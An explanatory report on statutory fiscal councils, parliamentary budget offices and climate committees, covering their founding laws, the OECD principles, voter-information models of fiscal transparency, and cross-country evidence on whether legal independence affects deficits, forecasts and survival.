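# Statutory analytic bodies: what legal mandates, guaranteed publication and protected budgets did for their influence and survival

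## What statutory analytic bodies are and what the law gives them

A statutory analytic body is a public organisation that a parliament creates by law to analyse government policy without government instructions about its findings. Fiscal councils and parliamentary budget offices do this for the public finances, climate committees for emissions targets, and planning bureaus for the wider economy. These bodies make forecasts, estimate costs and check whether a government is keeping to its own targets, but they rarely make decisions, and with a few exceptions ministers are free to ignore them. The Netherlands and the United States have had one for decades, but most were created in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Council Dataset*, a manual from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), counted 54 fiscal councils operating at the end of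 2024, more than three times the number at the time of the crisis.

Governments can also get outside analysis without passing a law. A minister can ask an economist for a review, or appoint a commission that reports and disbands, and both are quicker to set up than a statutory body. This raises the question of whether a statute leads legislators, ministers and journalists to use a body's work more, and whether it helps the body last longer. Simply comparing bodies with and without a statute can't settle either question, because governments that already want scrutiny are more likely to create independent bodies.

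### Legal basis and permanence

An act of parliament establishes a statutory body and sets its tasks, so formally abolishing the body takes another act. The body can still lose its money and staff while remaining in law. An ad hoc body is a commission, review or panel that a government sets up for one question and dissolves after it reports, whether or not it has legal powers.

A body's legal basis and its permanence vary separately, so the term "statutory" can mislead. A British "statutory inquiry" is an ad hoc body that a minister sets up under the Inquiries Act 2005. Its chair may compel people to testify and hand over documents, with criminal penalties for refusal, and few permanent analytic bodies have powers that strong. The inquiry ends once the chair has reported and confirmed that the work is done, or sooner if the minister gives notice. No act names the particular inquiry, and none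 is needed to close it.

Sweden has the reverse arrangement. Its Fiscal Policy Council is permanent and reports every May, but it is based on a 2007 government regulation, which a cabinet can in principle rewrite without an act of parliament. Other countries fall in between. Mongolia's council began under a parliamentary resolution in 2017 and got a basis in law only in 2023. Georgia's budget office is based on the parliament's rules of procedure.

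The IMF's definition of a fiscal council covers all of these. It includes any permanent agency with a "statutory or executive mandate" to assess the government's fiscal policies, plans and performance, publicly and free from partisan influence, against official objectives such as the long-term sustainability of the public finances. The agency must therefore be permanent, but it need not be created by an act of parliament. Alonso and colleagues also treat independence as what separates a fiscal council from an ad hoc advisory panel appointed by a government.

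### The main bodies

Eight bodies matter most for comparing analytic bodies with and without a legal basis. Six are still clearly statutory. The table gives the founding instrument of each body, whether or not it survived.

The two exceptions are the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), which is part of a ministry although an act sets its task, and the US Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995.

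| Body | Country | Year | Founding instrument | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPB | Netherlands | 1945, in law 1947 | Law Concerning the Preparation of a Central Economic Plan | Economic and budget forecasts; costing of party manifestos on request |
| Office of Technology Assessment | United States | 1972 | Technology Assessment Act | Studies for Congress of the likely effects of technologies |
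| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | United States | 1974 | Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act | Budget projections and cost estimates of bills for Congress |
| Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO) | Canada | 2006 | Federal Accountability Act | Analysis of budgets; costing of proposals for committees and members |
| Climate Change Committee | United Kingdom | 2008 | Climate Change Act | Advice on emissions targets; yearly progress report |
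| Fiscal Council | Hungary | 2009 | Act on Economic State Management and Budget Responsibility (2008); new act 2011 | Opinions on the draft budget and on public debt |
| Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) | United Kingdom | 2010, in law 2011 | Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act | Official forecasts; reports on the sustainability of the public finances |
| Climate Change Authority | Australia | 2011 | Climate Change Authority Act | Reviews of climate policy and advice to government |

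The CPB and the OBR were operating before their acts passed. The OBR's act has special rules for appointing people who already ran the "non-statutory" office. Canada's *Federal Accountability Act* (2006) created the PBO, and the *Budget Implementation Act, 2017, No. 1* (2017) replaced the relevant sections.

### What a founding law can contain

A parliament can include some provisions in a founding law and leave out others, so two statutory bodies can have very little in common.

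Every such law has to set the body's task. The UK Parliament's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* (2011) gives the OBR the duty to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances, with forecasts at least twice each financial year. It gives the office "complete discretion" over how to do this, but forbids it to consider the effect of alternative policies. The OBR can therefore cost a tax cut that the chancellor plans, but not one that the opposition proposes. In Canada, by contrast, the Parliament of Canada Act (1985), as later amended, requires the PBO to estimate the cost of a proposal for any member who asks, and of campaign proposals for parties before an election.

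Access to information matters because analysts outside a finance ministry depend on the data inside it. The Canadian act entitles the PBO to "free and timely access" to any information that its mandate requires, with exceptions that include cabinet confidences and legal privilege. An official who refuses must justify the refusal in writing, and the PBO may then notify the Speakers or a committee. The right was narrower when the Parliament of Canada (2006) first adopted it, covering only "financial or economic data". Legislators can also protect the right against later laws. Under the U.S. Congress' *United States Code* (2024), a statute passed after September 2024 can narrow the CBO's access to agency data only if it does so expressly and cites the paragraph that contains this protection.

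Guaranteed publication means a legal duty or right to publish that the government cannot block or delay. The OBR must publish each of its main reports, lay it before Parliament and send the Treasury a copy. Canada's PBO delivers a report to whoever requested it and must make it public one business day later. This guarantee is far from universal. Mexico's parliamentary budget centre needs permission from the Secretary General of the Chamber of Deputies to release its work, and Uganda's parliamentary budget office does not publish its reports. Alonso and colleagues list both as fiscal councils, even though their definition requires public assessment.

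A protected budget is funding that the government of the day cannot easily cut. The UK Parliament wrote a weak and a strong version into the same 2011 act. The Treasury pays the OBR what it "considers appropriate", on whatever conditions it thinks fit. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, sends its budget estimate to a commission of parliamentarians, who review it and lay it before the House of Commons. Malta's law goes further and sets a minimum budget that rises with inflation. The IMF manual nonetheless records the OBR's budget as safeguarded, presumably because it counts a separate budget line as a safeguard, although a finance minister can cut such a line much more easily than a legal minimum.

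Rules on appointment and dismissal determine who can punish the head of the body for an unwelcome finding. The chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair, and may dismiss the chair only on listed grounds such as misconduct. The CBO's director has a four-year term and must be chosen "without regard to political affiliation", but either chamber of Congress can remove the director by resolution, and the law lists no grounds for removal.

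Lastly, a law can put a duty on the government itself. The UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008* (2008) requires the Climate Change Committee to report each year on progress towards the country's emissions targets. Section 37 then requires the minister to lay before Parliament a response to the Committee's points by 15 October, a date the minister can extend by order. A "comply or explain" rule is stricter than this duty to reply, because the government must follow the body's assessment or say publicly why it does not. Two arrangements are stricter still. The CPB's forecasts bind the Dutch government when it draws up its budget, and Hungary's Fiscal Council must consent before parliament's final vote on the budget. That consent rule gives the Council a veto, so its work is no longer purely analytic.

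### The OECD Principles

The *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) is the nearest thing to an international standard. It comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. It defines an independent fiscal institution as a publicly funded body, under the statutory authority of the executive or the legislature, that provides non-partisan oversight and analysis of fiscal policy, including forward-looking analysis. Fiscal councils and parliamentary budget offices both qualify. The 22 principles fall under nine headings: fit with local conditions, independence from party politics, mandate, resources, relations with parliament, access to government data, openness, communication and outside evaluation.

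The OECD's principles say legislation should set the body's mandate, the head's term and the grounds for dismissal, who may request analysis, and access to information, including any limits on it. The principles are less firm on funding, saying that resources should match the mandate and that multiyear funding commitments "may further enhance" independence. Those on transparency, communications and evaluation mostly concern how the body operates once it exists, rather than what belongs in its statute.

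The first OECD principle is the hardest to legislate for, because no clause can provide the commitment and consensus across the political spectrum that the OECD says such a body needs to be "effective and enduring". When the OECD (2025) checked a draft law for Northern Ireland's fiscal council against the principles, it marked this one "Not applicable to the text of the Bill", though it could criticise the bill for leaving out provisions on dealings with the legislature and the media.

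The Principles also record professional opinion, formed over more than two years of discussion among budget officials and the heads of existing institutions, who had an obvious interest in strong protections and long experience of working without them. The OECD did not recommend that every country set up such a body, and accepted that other arrangements "may serve some countries equally well".

### Formal and actual independence

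An analytic body can have actual independence, exercised in practice, without much formal independence, written in law. The CPB is the standard example. The minister of economic affairs appoints its director, in consultation with other ministers, and Alonso and colleagues code its legal independence as "No", but they describe it as fully independent in the content of its work and its research methods. A 2012 protocol bars ministers from instructing it on either, but the protocol is a ministerial order, and a later cabinet could presumably rewrite it.

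Practice can also come before law. According to the UK government's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011), the OBR's legal right to information continued an existing practice of using data from across government. Any value the clause has would show up only when a department wanted to stop sharing, so a comparison of the months before and after the act might show no change even if the clause is useful.

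Formal independence also depends on documents other than statute. The OBR lists four documents that govern it, including the act and the Charter for Budget Responsibility. The Treasury writes the charter and the House of Commons approves it. The charter can give guidance on the timing of forecasts but not on the methods.

Gaps in the other direction, where the government delivers less than the law requires, are harder to detect through desk research. The IMF codes Iran's parliamentary research centre as legally independent, although the speaker of parliament chairs its board. The manual covers legal arrangements but not how far they are followed. Actual independence has to be inferred from whether the body publishes findings that embarrass the government, whether its heads serve out their terms, and whether its budget falls after a critical report.

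### Measuring uptake and durability

Uptake is the observable use of a body's analysis in debates, decisions, laws or the press. Researchers can count citations in parliamentary records and newspapers, requests from legislators, official replies, and cases where a government adopted a forecast or changed a bill. The OECD has tried a broader measure, the 2024 Fiscal Advocacy Index, which gives 35 national institutions up to one point each for independence, analytical focus, communications apparatus and communications impact. The average score for communications impact was 0.14, the lowest of the four, compared with 0.6 for independence.

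Canada's PBO, the CPB, the OBR and the CBO scored well above the other bodies on impact, at 0.62 to 0.68. The IMF codes one of them, the CPB, as lacking legal independence. The OECD attributes the four bodies' higher scores to the natural advantage of larger institutions with an official role in forecasting. This suggests that the clause setting a body's task may do more to build its audience than the clauses protecting it, though four cases cannot establish that.

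Counting mentions misses some influence. The OECD notes that the CBO gives Congress confidential estimates while members are still drafting a bill. If a sponsor then drops an expensive provision, there is no citation to count. Mentions can also overstate influence, since a politician may quote a report to support a decision already made.

A statutory analytic body is durable if it survives and keeps its staff, tasks and independence when governments change or turn against it. Age is the simplest measure of durability but a poor one on its own, because a body can keep its name after it has stopped doing its work. Better evidence comes from tracking staff numbers, real-terms budgets, changes to the legal mandate and early departures of heads across each change of government. The IMF's dataset is large, but it cannot be used to calculate a survival rate because its manual lists only councils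 that were active at the end of 2024, leaving out any that were abolished before then.

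## Theory: why a law might or might not matter

Economists have a detailed theory of how published independent analysis could improve government, but a much less developed one of why the analysts should need the backing of an act of parliament.

### What independent analysis does for voters

The main model comes from Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof (2017), in *The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils*, which they revised in 2021. An incumbent party faces an election against a challenger. Before the vote it provides public services worth

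competence + luck + borrowing

where competence means how much the party can get out of a given pot of money, and luck is the state of the economy. Whoever wins the election has to repay the debt. Voters experience the services directly, but have only rough information about the three things behind them.

Borrowing therefore makes an incumbent look more competent than it is. Voters in the model know that every incumbent has this temptation, and they discount for it. But an incumbent that held back would look less competent than it is, so it borrows anyway and the country ends up with too much debt. The incumbent also overspends because it may lose office and leave its rival to repay the debt.

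How much an incumbent gains from borrowing depends on what voters know. If it borrows one euro more than they expect, their estimate of its competence rises by the fraction

(e + k) / (p + e + c + k)

Each letter stands for a precision, so a higher number means less uncertainty: p for what voters know about politicians' competence in general, e for how steady the economy is, c for direct information about this incumbent's competence, and k for information about the economy's luck. If all four are set to an invented value of 1, the extra euro raises apparent competence by half a euro. Raising only c to 4 reduces that to about 0.29, while raising only k to 4 increases it to about 0.71.

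The second result complicates the usual argument for fiscal councils, which is that they let voters tell bad luck from bad policy. In the model, voters who can account for luck attribute more of the remaining outcome to competence, which gives governments a stronger incentive to borrow in order to look competent. Information about competence itself reduces debt, at least when voters judge parties mainly on competence. Real councils provide both kinds of information, and the model cannot show which effect is larger in practice.

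In the 2021 version of the model, a noisy signal about the debt makes no difference, because voters have already worked out how much the incumbent will borrow and a noisy figure cannot show that they are wrong. In the 2017 IMF version, Beetsma and colleagues gave voters some chance of seeing the exact debt, and raising that chance lowered borrowing. If this carries over to real councils, an official figure that settles an argument is more useful than one more estimate among many.

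The model leaves out forecasts, but a similar logic seems to apply to them. A finance ministry that predicts strong growth can plan more spending without showing a larger deficit, and can blame the economy if revenue falls short. That excuse is weaker if an outside body published a gloomier forecast at the time.

### Why a government would tie its own hands

In this model, the parties choose a level of transparency at the start and cannot change it later. Real governments can, and many would want to. Beetsma and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations with randomly drawn values, comparing high and low transparency about competence. In almost three quarters of them, voters always preferred high transparency, while the incumbent preferred it only if its electoral advantage was not too large. Voters never favoured it less than the incumbent did. A government that sets up a council while it is behind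 in the polls may therefore regret it once its support recovers.

A law could make the earlier choice harder to reverse, because repealing an act takes parliamentary time that ministers want for other bills, gives the opposition a chance to debate the decision, and suggests that the government has something to hide.

A government might accept this for several reasons. It may want insurance against its opponents. Beetsma and colleagues cite Hanssen's earlier work on courts, in which governments in close contests favour an independent judiciary because the judges will still be there when the other side takes office. A government may also want credibility. Beetsma and colleagues suggest that governments created many new councils after the 2008 crisis partly to signal a stronger commitment to sound budgets. Some governments, mainly in the euro area, were also meeting a treaty obligation, and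 Beetsma and colleagues expect councils created under outside pressure to be especially vulnerable.

From the late 1980s, many countries made their central banks legally independent so that politicians could not push for low interest rates before elections. Debrun (2011), in *Democratic Accountability, Deficit Bias, and Independent Fiscal Agencies*, argues that the parallel with fiscal councils is flawed, because fiscal policy is too political for anyone to hand it credibly to unelected officials. Debrun, Kinda and colleagues (2013), in *The Functions and Impact of Fiscal Councils*, found no country that had done so. A central bank sets interest rates, whereas a fiscal council can only persuade, by raising what the IMF team call the "reputational and electoral costs" of bad policy. Legal independence therefore protects a central bank's decisions, but only a council's ability to speak.

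### Amendment, selection and substitution

A parliament can amend the laws it enacts. How much that weakens a law depends on how many people have to agree to the change. A prime minister with a disciplined majority in one chamber can repeal an act in weeks, but a US president needs both houses of Congress. Keefer and Stasavage argued that a central bank's legal independence works only where checks and balances make it hard to reverse.

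Selection is a more serious problem for anyone trying to measure the effect of a law, because governments open to scrutiny are more likely to create independent bodies. Governments also design these bodies, and presumably create ones they expect to tolerate. The 2017 version of the model predicts that very popular incumbents will often prefer no council, and Beetsma and colleagues note that countries without one tend to have stronger executives. Some governments may also create a council for show and then deny it adequate money and data. In a VoxEU column, Beetsma and Debrun scored existing councils on features such as political independence and the ability to communicate with the public, to separate "smokescreens" from genuine attempts to inform voters. By their measure, almost two thirds looked relatively well designed.

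A government stuck with a body it dislikes can also find ways round the law. Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, call this the seesaw effect. In their model, a lobby pays a politician for favours, and a reform makes one kind of favour harder to grant. If the reform is strong enough and the underlying politics stay the same, the politician grants favours through another policy instrument instead. This can leave everyone worse off, because the politician was already using the instrument that did the least harm.

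Acemoglu and colleagues use Colombia as an example. In the 1970s President Pastrana could direct the central bank to give easy credit to firms and sectors whose support he wanted. President Samper, in office after the bank became independent in 1991, used public-sector wages and military spending instead. Across 52 countries, Acemoglu and colleagues found that central bank reform was associated with lower inflation mainly where politicians faced moderate constraints. Where constraints were strong, inflation was already low, and where they were weak, politicians could usually undermine the reform. Government spending also tended to rise after reform in the middle group. This finding is less certain than the one on inflation, and they caution against reading either as cause and effect.

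Governments can also get around legal protections through appointments. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They rated each governor's independence from the government using biographies, press coverage and a survey of 262 economists. Stronger legal protection was not associated with more independent governors. Where the bank had also gained control of monetary policy, reforms meant to shield governors from politics were associated with more political appointments. Governments have more reason to capture a central bank than a fiscal council, so the effect on councils is probably weaker, though appointments would be just as effective a way to capture one.

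### The cheapest route to silence

A small example shows what this implies for the design of a law. Suppose a government wants to stop a critical fiscal council from embarrassing it. It can close the council, cut its budget, leave its top post vacant, or leave it alone and ignore its reports. Each option does the government some political damage, and it chooses the least damaging. The column for ignoring the reports shows the damage the reports themselves do, so it also measures the council's influence. All the numbers are invented.

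| Legal position of the council | Close it | Cut its budget | Leave top post vacant | Ignore its reports | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial order only | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 | Close it (5) |
| Act of parliament | 40 | 15 | 10 | 30 | Vacancy (10) |
| Act that is twice as hard to repeal | 80 | 15 | 10 | 30 | Vacancy (10) |
| The same, with a deadline for filling the post | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | Cut budget (15) |
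| The same, with a protected budget | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 | Ignore reports (30) |
| The same, with a comply-or-explain duty | 80 | 60 | 50 | 45 | Ignore reports (45) |

Moving the council from a ministerial order into an act makes it eight times as hard to close but only twice as hard to silence (the difficulty rises from 5 to 10), because the government can leave the top post empty. Making the act twice as hard to repeal then adds no protection. The council is only as hard to silence as the easiest of the four methods allows, so making one method harder helps only while it is the easiest, and only until it is as hard as the next easiest.

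The last column also helps explain how long a body survives. If the council's reports did damage worth only 3, the government would leave it alone even without an act. If they did damage worth 70, the government would go back to leaving the top post vacant, despite every protection in the table. A body whose reports nobody reads is therefore fairly safe, and its long life is weak evidence that the law protected it.

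The four costs in the example may not be independent. If an act passed with support from all parties, a budget cut might look like an insult to parliament. The statute would then raise several of the costs at once and have more effect than the table shows. Governments can also combine routes or misjudge them, as the Swedish government perhaps did when it tried and failed to cut the funding of its Fiscal Policy Council after unwelcome criticism.

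### Influence without a legal basis

A rival account traces influence to reputation rather than law. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) that some US federal agencies won autonomy in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries by building a reputation among groups whose support politicians needed. Overruling such an agency became politically risky, whatever its statute provided. A good reputation therefore raises every column of the table, including how hard it is to ignore the reports, which most statutes do not affect.

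Research on scientific advice supports a similar conclusion. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues looked at cases that included water management in the United States, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. In a follow-up journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the team concluded that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work if they strengthen salience, credibility and legitimacy at the same time. Analysis is salient if it answers a question the decision-maker has at that moment, credible if it is technically sound, and legitimate if the people affected think the process was fair to them.

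A statute can help with each of these. A reporting date tied to the budget makes analysis timely, access to government data makes it more accurate, and rules on appointments make it look less partisan. But a statute cannot make a bad forecast credible, and other arrangements can have the same effects, as they seem to for the Dutch CPB.

### What each kind of evidence should show

The two accounts lead to different predictions.

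| Evidence | If the law matters | If it only reflects political will |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons across countries | Stronger laws go with better results even among countries with similar politics | The difference fades once the politics are similar |
| Before and after a change in the law | Use or independence shifts after the act takes effect | The shift comes earlier, with a change of government, or never |
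| Records of use | Citations and official replies hold up when a less friendly party takes office | They rise and fall with the party in power |
| Single decisions | Ministers publish or respond because a clause obliges them to | They do the same where no clause applies |
| Hostile governments | They avoid the routes that the law blocks and use the ones it leaves open | They get rid of the body, or spare it, whatever the law provides |
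| Temporary commissions | Their work loses force once the minister who appointed them leaves | Willing governments use it as much as they use statutory analysis |

Governments that inherited a body offer the best test, because they did not choose it. On the reputation account, a body's age and track record should also predict its use better than its legal form does. A new statutory office would therefore start with little influence, possibly much less than an old office without a statute.

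All of this evidence is hard to interpret because when a law deters a government from attacking a body, there is no event to study. Collections of dramatic conflicts therefore include too many laws that failed, and counts of quiet years mix bodies that the law protected with bodies that nobody thought worth attacking.

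## Statistical comparisons across countries

Fiscal councils are probably the only statutory analytic bodies common enough for statistical comparison. Economists have tested whether countries with a council run smaller deficits, publish more realistic forecasts and keep to their own budget limits. Most of these studies use panel data, meaning figures for many countries over many years, and most find that having a council is associated with better budgeting. It is much harder to tell whether legal protection contributed to this, and none of the studies covers how long councils last.

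### Deficits with and without a council

Debrun and colleagues at the IMF followed 58 advanced and emerging economies from 1990 to 2011, about half of which set up a council during that time. The outcome they studied was the primary balance, which is government revenue minus spending, excluding interest on debt. They controlled for the previous year's balance and debt, booms and slumps, and the strength of the country's fiscal rules, which are lasting numerical limits on deficits, debt or spending. They also gave each country its own baseline, so the results mostly reflect how a country's balance changed once it had a council, rather than permanent differences between countries such as Sweden and Greece.

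They ran the regression once for having any council, and again for each of several features. The table gives the estimated difference in the primary balance in a single year. The ranges are approximate and were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Country has a council that... | Difference in primary balance (% of GDP) | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| exists, with any features | +0.54 | −0.2 to 1.3 |
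| has legal guarantees of independence | +0.93 | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| has safeguards on its budget | +0.39 | −0.7 to 1.5 |
| has a high media impact | +0.90 | 0.1 to 1.7 |
| assesses official forecasts | +1.29 | 0.4 to 2.2 |
| costs policy measures | +1.36 | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| monitors fiscal rules | +1.52 | 0.5 to 2.6 |

The estimates are too imprecise to conclude that legal independence and press coverage help while protecting the budget makes no difference, even though the central estimates suggest it. The range for budget safeguards runs from somewhat harmful to more helpful than the central estimate for legal independence, so the data can't show which of the two helps more. The gap between legally independent councils (0.93) and councils in general (0.54) is also small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

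Each row also mixes the effect of having a council with the effect of the feature it covers. The row for legal independence, for example, compares countries that had a legally independent council with all the others, most of which had no council. Separating the two effects would take a regression that includes both variables, and this might not have worked because the features overlap so much. Legal independence had a correlation of 0.89 with high media impact and 0.75 with budget safeguards, where 1 would mean that two features always occur together. Part of this overlap may arise because a country without a council presumably scores zero on every feature.

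The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. In this model about 82 percent of any change in the primary balance carries over into the next year, so a gain of 0.93 points in the first year would grow to roughly 3 points of GDP by the fifth. An office with a few dozen staff and no power over the budget seems unlikely to bring about such a large austerity programme. More likely, many governments set up a council at about the time they had decided to cut the deficit anyway.

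Debrun and colleagues raise this possibility, so they describe their results only as correlations. They also point out that more than half of the world's councils dated from after 2005, so many contributed only a few years of data, and those years included the financial crisis.

Debrun and Kinda (2014), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, likewise associated "well-designed" councils with stronger public finances and better forecasts. But both had worked on the 2013 study and they used the IMF dataset built for it, so their paper adds little independent evidence.

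### Forecasts and compliance with rules

A council's influence may be easier to detect in forecasts than in deficits, because a ministry can correct a forecast much faster than a deficit. Debrun and colleagues compared official year-ahead forecasts with the results in 26 countries between 1998 and 2010. Where there was a council, forecasts of the primary balance were about 0.8 percentage points of GDP less optimistic, and the average absolute error was smaller by about the same amount.

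Legal protection seems to have added little here. The reduction in optimism was 0.91 points for legally independent councils and 0.82 for those with budget safeguards, against 0.78 for councils of any kind. The estimates for "any council" and "high media impact" are identical, presumably because every council in this smaller sample counted as having a high media impact, so the media result is uninformative.

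Forecasts of economic growth were more accurate in countries with a council, but not clearly less optimistic. Debrun and colleagues suggest that a doctored growth forecast is easy to spot because banks and international organisations publish their own, whereas outsiders find it much harder to check how a given growth rate will affect the budget. If so, a council adds most where few others can do the calculations.

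These regressions, unlike the study of deficits, had no separate baseline for each country. They compared countries that had councils directly with countries that didn't, so an apparent effect of a council may come from a finance ministry that was always careful.

Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, found that euro-area governments whose deficits were already above the EU limit of 3 percent of GDP systematically and wrongly predicted rapid improvement. These governments had a clear motive to mislead. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that this excess optimism was smaller in countries where an independent institution produced the budget forecasts.

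A difference that appears where governments are most tempted to cheat is harder to attribute to national character than a difference in averages. It still isn't proof, because a government willing to hand over its forecasts may also be less inclined to cheat. The finding concerns bodies that supply the forecast themselves, as the Dutch CPB does for the economic forecasts behind the budget, so it is much more relevant to the tasks a law assigns than to the protections it offers. A council that only comments on the ministry's figures may have a weaker effect.

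Roel Beetsma, who co-wrote the model of voters and debt described in the theory section, later studied councils' work on forecasts and their monitoring of fiscal rules with Debrun and other colleagues. Their paper, *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), used the IMF's 2016 data on councils. It found that having a council was associated with more accurate and "possibly less optimistic" budget forecasts, and with greater compliance with fiscal rules. They called this evidence tentative because most councils were young and very different from one another.

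### How the studies deal with selection

Selection could account for all of these results. Giving each country its own baseline removes the effect of anything about the country that stays the same, but not the effect of a change in what voters want. If voters elect a government that wants to balance the budget, and it sets up a council in its first year and cuts spending in its second, the cuts will show up in the regression as an effect of the council.

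Later panel studies mostly found similar results. Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues (2024) summarise several of them in *Independent fiscal institutions*, an OECD working paper. Căpraru, Georgescu and Sprincean linked councils in the EU to lower deficits and, in a 2023 paper, linked councils to a lower risk of government default. A 2023 paper by Beetsma and others found better budget results where highly influential councils produced or evaluated the economic forecasts. That result is hard to interpret, since a council may be influential because its government is willing to listen.

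*How the Fiscal Council Rules Influence the Fiscal Stability* (Mkiyes, 2023), a conference paper on EU countries from 2011 to 2021, reports a "strong causal relationship" between fiscal councils and better public finances. This is one of the boldest claims, but its support is among the weakest. The method again relies on a separate baseline for each country, which can't establish cause by itself. The period makes cause even harder to establish, because the euro area was in a debt crisis in 2011 and deficits were likely to shrink afterwards anyway, while EU law was pushing governments to create councils.

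That push could in principle provide a better test, because some governments had little choice. From January 2013, a European treaty required euro-area countries to have an independent body that monitored national fiscal rules and produced or assessed the forecasts behind the budget. The main IMF sample ends in 2011, before this requirement took effect. Studying the countries that acted only because of the treaty would avoid some of the selection problem, but they acted at about the same time and several were under pressure from lenders to cut their deficits.

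Even that study would provide more evidence about councils than about legal protection. The treaty required a body but left governments a lot of freedom over its form. Finland, for example, extended the remit of its national audit office. A government could therefore meet the obligation with a strong council or a weak one, and its choice would reflect how much scrutiny it wanted.

Few people have done this research. Xavier Debrun co-wrote the voter model and the 2013, 2014 and 2018 studies, and the IMF advises governments on setting up councils. This is no reason to think the results are wrong, but a replication by economists with no stake in councils would be more useful than another paper from the same group.

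### The IMF's index of council quality

Studies like these need a measure of how good a council is, and the IMF now has one. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) turns the IMF's dataset of 54 councils into an index with three criteria, each scored between 0 and 1. Where a country has more than one council, the index uses the highest score.

The table lists every item and the points an invented council receives for each. The council produces its own forecasts, which the government must either use or explain why it does not. It has firm legal guarantees but too few staff and little press coverage.

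| Item | How to earn points | Invented council |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks and instruments** | | |
| Public reports | 1 for public reports, 2 if they have a high media impact | 1 of 2 |
| Role in the budget | 1 if the budget uses the council's forecast; 2 if that forecast is binding, or there is a comply-or-explain rule, formal consultation or hearings, or a power to stall the budget | 2 of 2 |
| **Independence and accountability** | | |
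| Legal independence | 1 if law or treaty guarantees it | 1 of 1 |
| Funding | 1 for budget safeguards or multi-year funding, 2 for both | 1 of 2 |
| Staff | 1 if it selects its own staff or has enough for its tasks, 2 for both | 1 of 2 |
| Information | 1 if legislation guarantees full and timely access | 1 of 1 |
| Forecasts | 1 if it prepares or assesses the economic forecasts used for the budget | 1 of 1 |
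| **Communications** | | |
| Strategy | 1 if internal, 2 if published | 1 of 2 |
| Publications | 1 for publishing reports or press releases | 1 of 1 |
| Media coverage | 1 for media events or appearances at parliamentary hearings | 1 of 1 |
| Content of reports | 1 each for forecasts, compliance with rules, debt sustainability and policy costs | 2 of 4 |

The simplest way to combine these points is to divide the total for each criterion by its maximum. The council then gets 3/4 for tasks, 5/7 for independence and 5/8 for communications, a total of 2.09 out of 3. Giving every item within a criterion equal weight would raise the total to 2.30.

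If parliament repealed a council's guarantee of legal independence, its most important legal protection, and changed nothing else, the council's index score would drop only to 1.95 with the first weighting, or to 2.10 with the second.

The index also gives a right to be consulted the same two points as a binding forecast, although Alonso and colleagues say that councils limited to consultation or comply-or-explain rules may have little impact on the budget. High media impact raises the score too, so the index mixes design with results. Using the total to test whether good design leads to influence would therefore be partly circular.

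### Strong rules and missed limits

Alonso and colleagues compared their council index with a similar index of how strong each country's fiscal rules are. The correlation was 0.55, and 0.62 among emerging and developing economies, so countries with well-designed rules tend to have well-designed councils.

Both indices describe institutions, mostly as they exist on paper, so the correlation of 0.55 between them is not evidence about outcomes. It would be the same whether governments kept to their rules or ignored them. Some of the correlation also arises because the two indices share inputs. Four of the ten basic points in the rules index are given for monitoring from outside the government, and part of that score comes from the IMF's own data on whether a council monitors the rules and how independent it is.

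Budget outcomes show a less clear pattern. From 2004 to 2024 countries exceeded the deficit limits in their rules 47 percent of the time on average, and their debt limits 44 percent of the time. Exceeding a limit is not always a breach, because many rules have an escape clause for emergencies and some limits bind only in a future year. The pandemic raised these figures, but between 2009 and 2019 about 20 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of emerging ones were already exceeding their deficit limits. About 60 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of the others were exceeding their debt limits. Advanced economies have higher-scoring councils on average, so a simple comparison would associate higher scores with better compliance on deficits and worse compliance on debt.

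The 47 percent does not show that councils failed either, because fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have a council and nobody knows how often governments would have exceeded their limits without one. Alonso and colleagues found that countries with stronger deficit rules had smaller overshoots, although the relationship was statistically significant only in advanced economies. They offer the new index as a tool for similar work on councils in the future.

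### Independence and impact in the OECD's indices

The OECD's indices are more useful on uptake, because they score independence and public impact separately. Casey (2024), in *From fiscal watchdogs to fiscal advocates*, the paper that introduced the Fiscal Advocacy Index, builds the independence score from four equal parts:

- **Leadership:** appointment on merit, fixed terms that don't follow the electoral cycle, and clear grounds for dismissal.
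- **Operations:** a basis in the constitution or an act of parliament, and control over staff, pay, work plan and website.
- **Resources:** a separate budget line, multi-year funding, a direct vote by the legislature, protection from changes by the executive, and a budget that has held up in practice.
- **Information:** a legal right of access, a way to enforce it, and written agreements with ministries.

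A body gets 0.05 of a possible 1 point on the score for being founded by act of parliament, the same as for having its own website. The score also mixes formal with actual independence, since it covers both the legal rules on funding and dismissal and whether governments have followed them.

Using a slightly different version of the same index, Caldera Sánchez and colleagues found that only 14 percent of institutions had multi-year funding guaranteed by law, while 54 percent had a guaranteed separate budget line. The rarity of multi-year guarantees, the stronger form of protection, may be one reason why it is hard to detect any benefit from them statistically.

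The CPB, the OBR, Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau and the Scottish Fiscal Commission, which all produce official forecasts, had the highest average independence. The IMF codes the CPB as not independent, so whether a regression counts it as independent depends on the dataset used.

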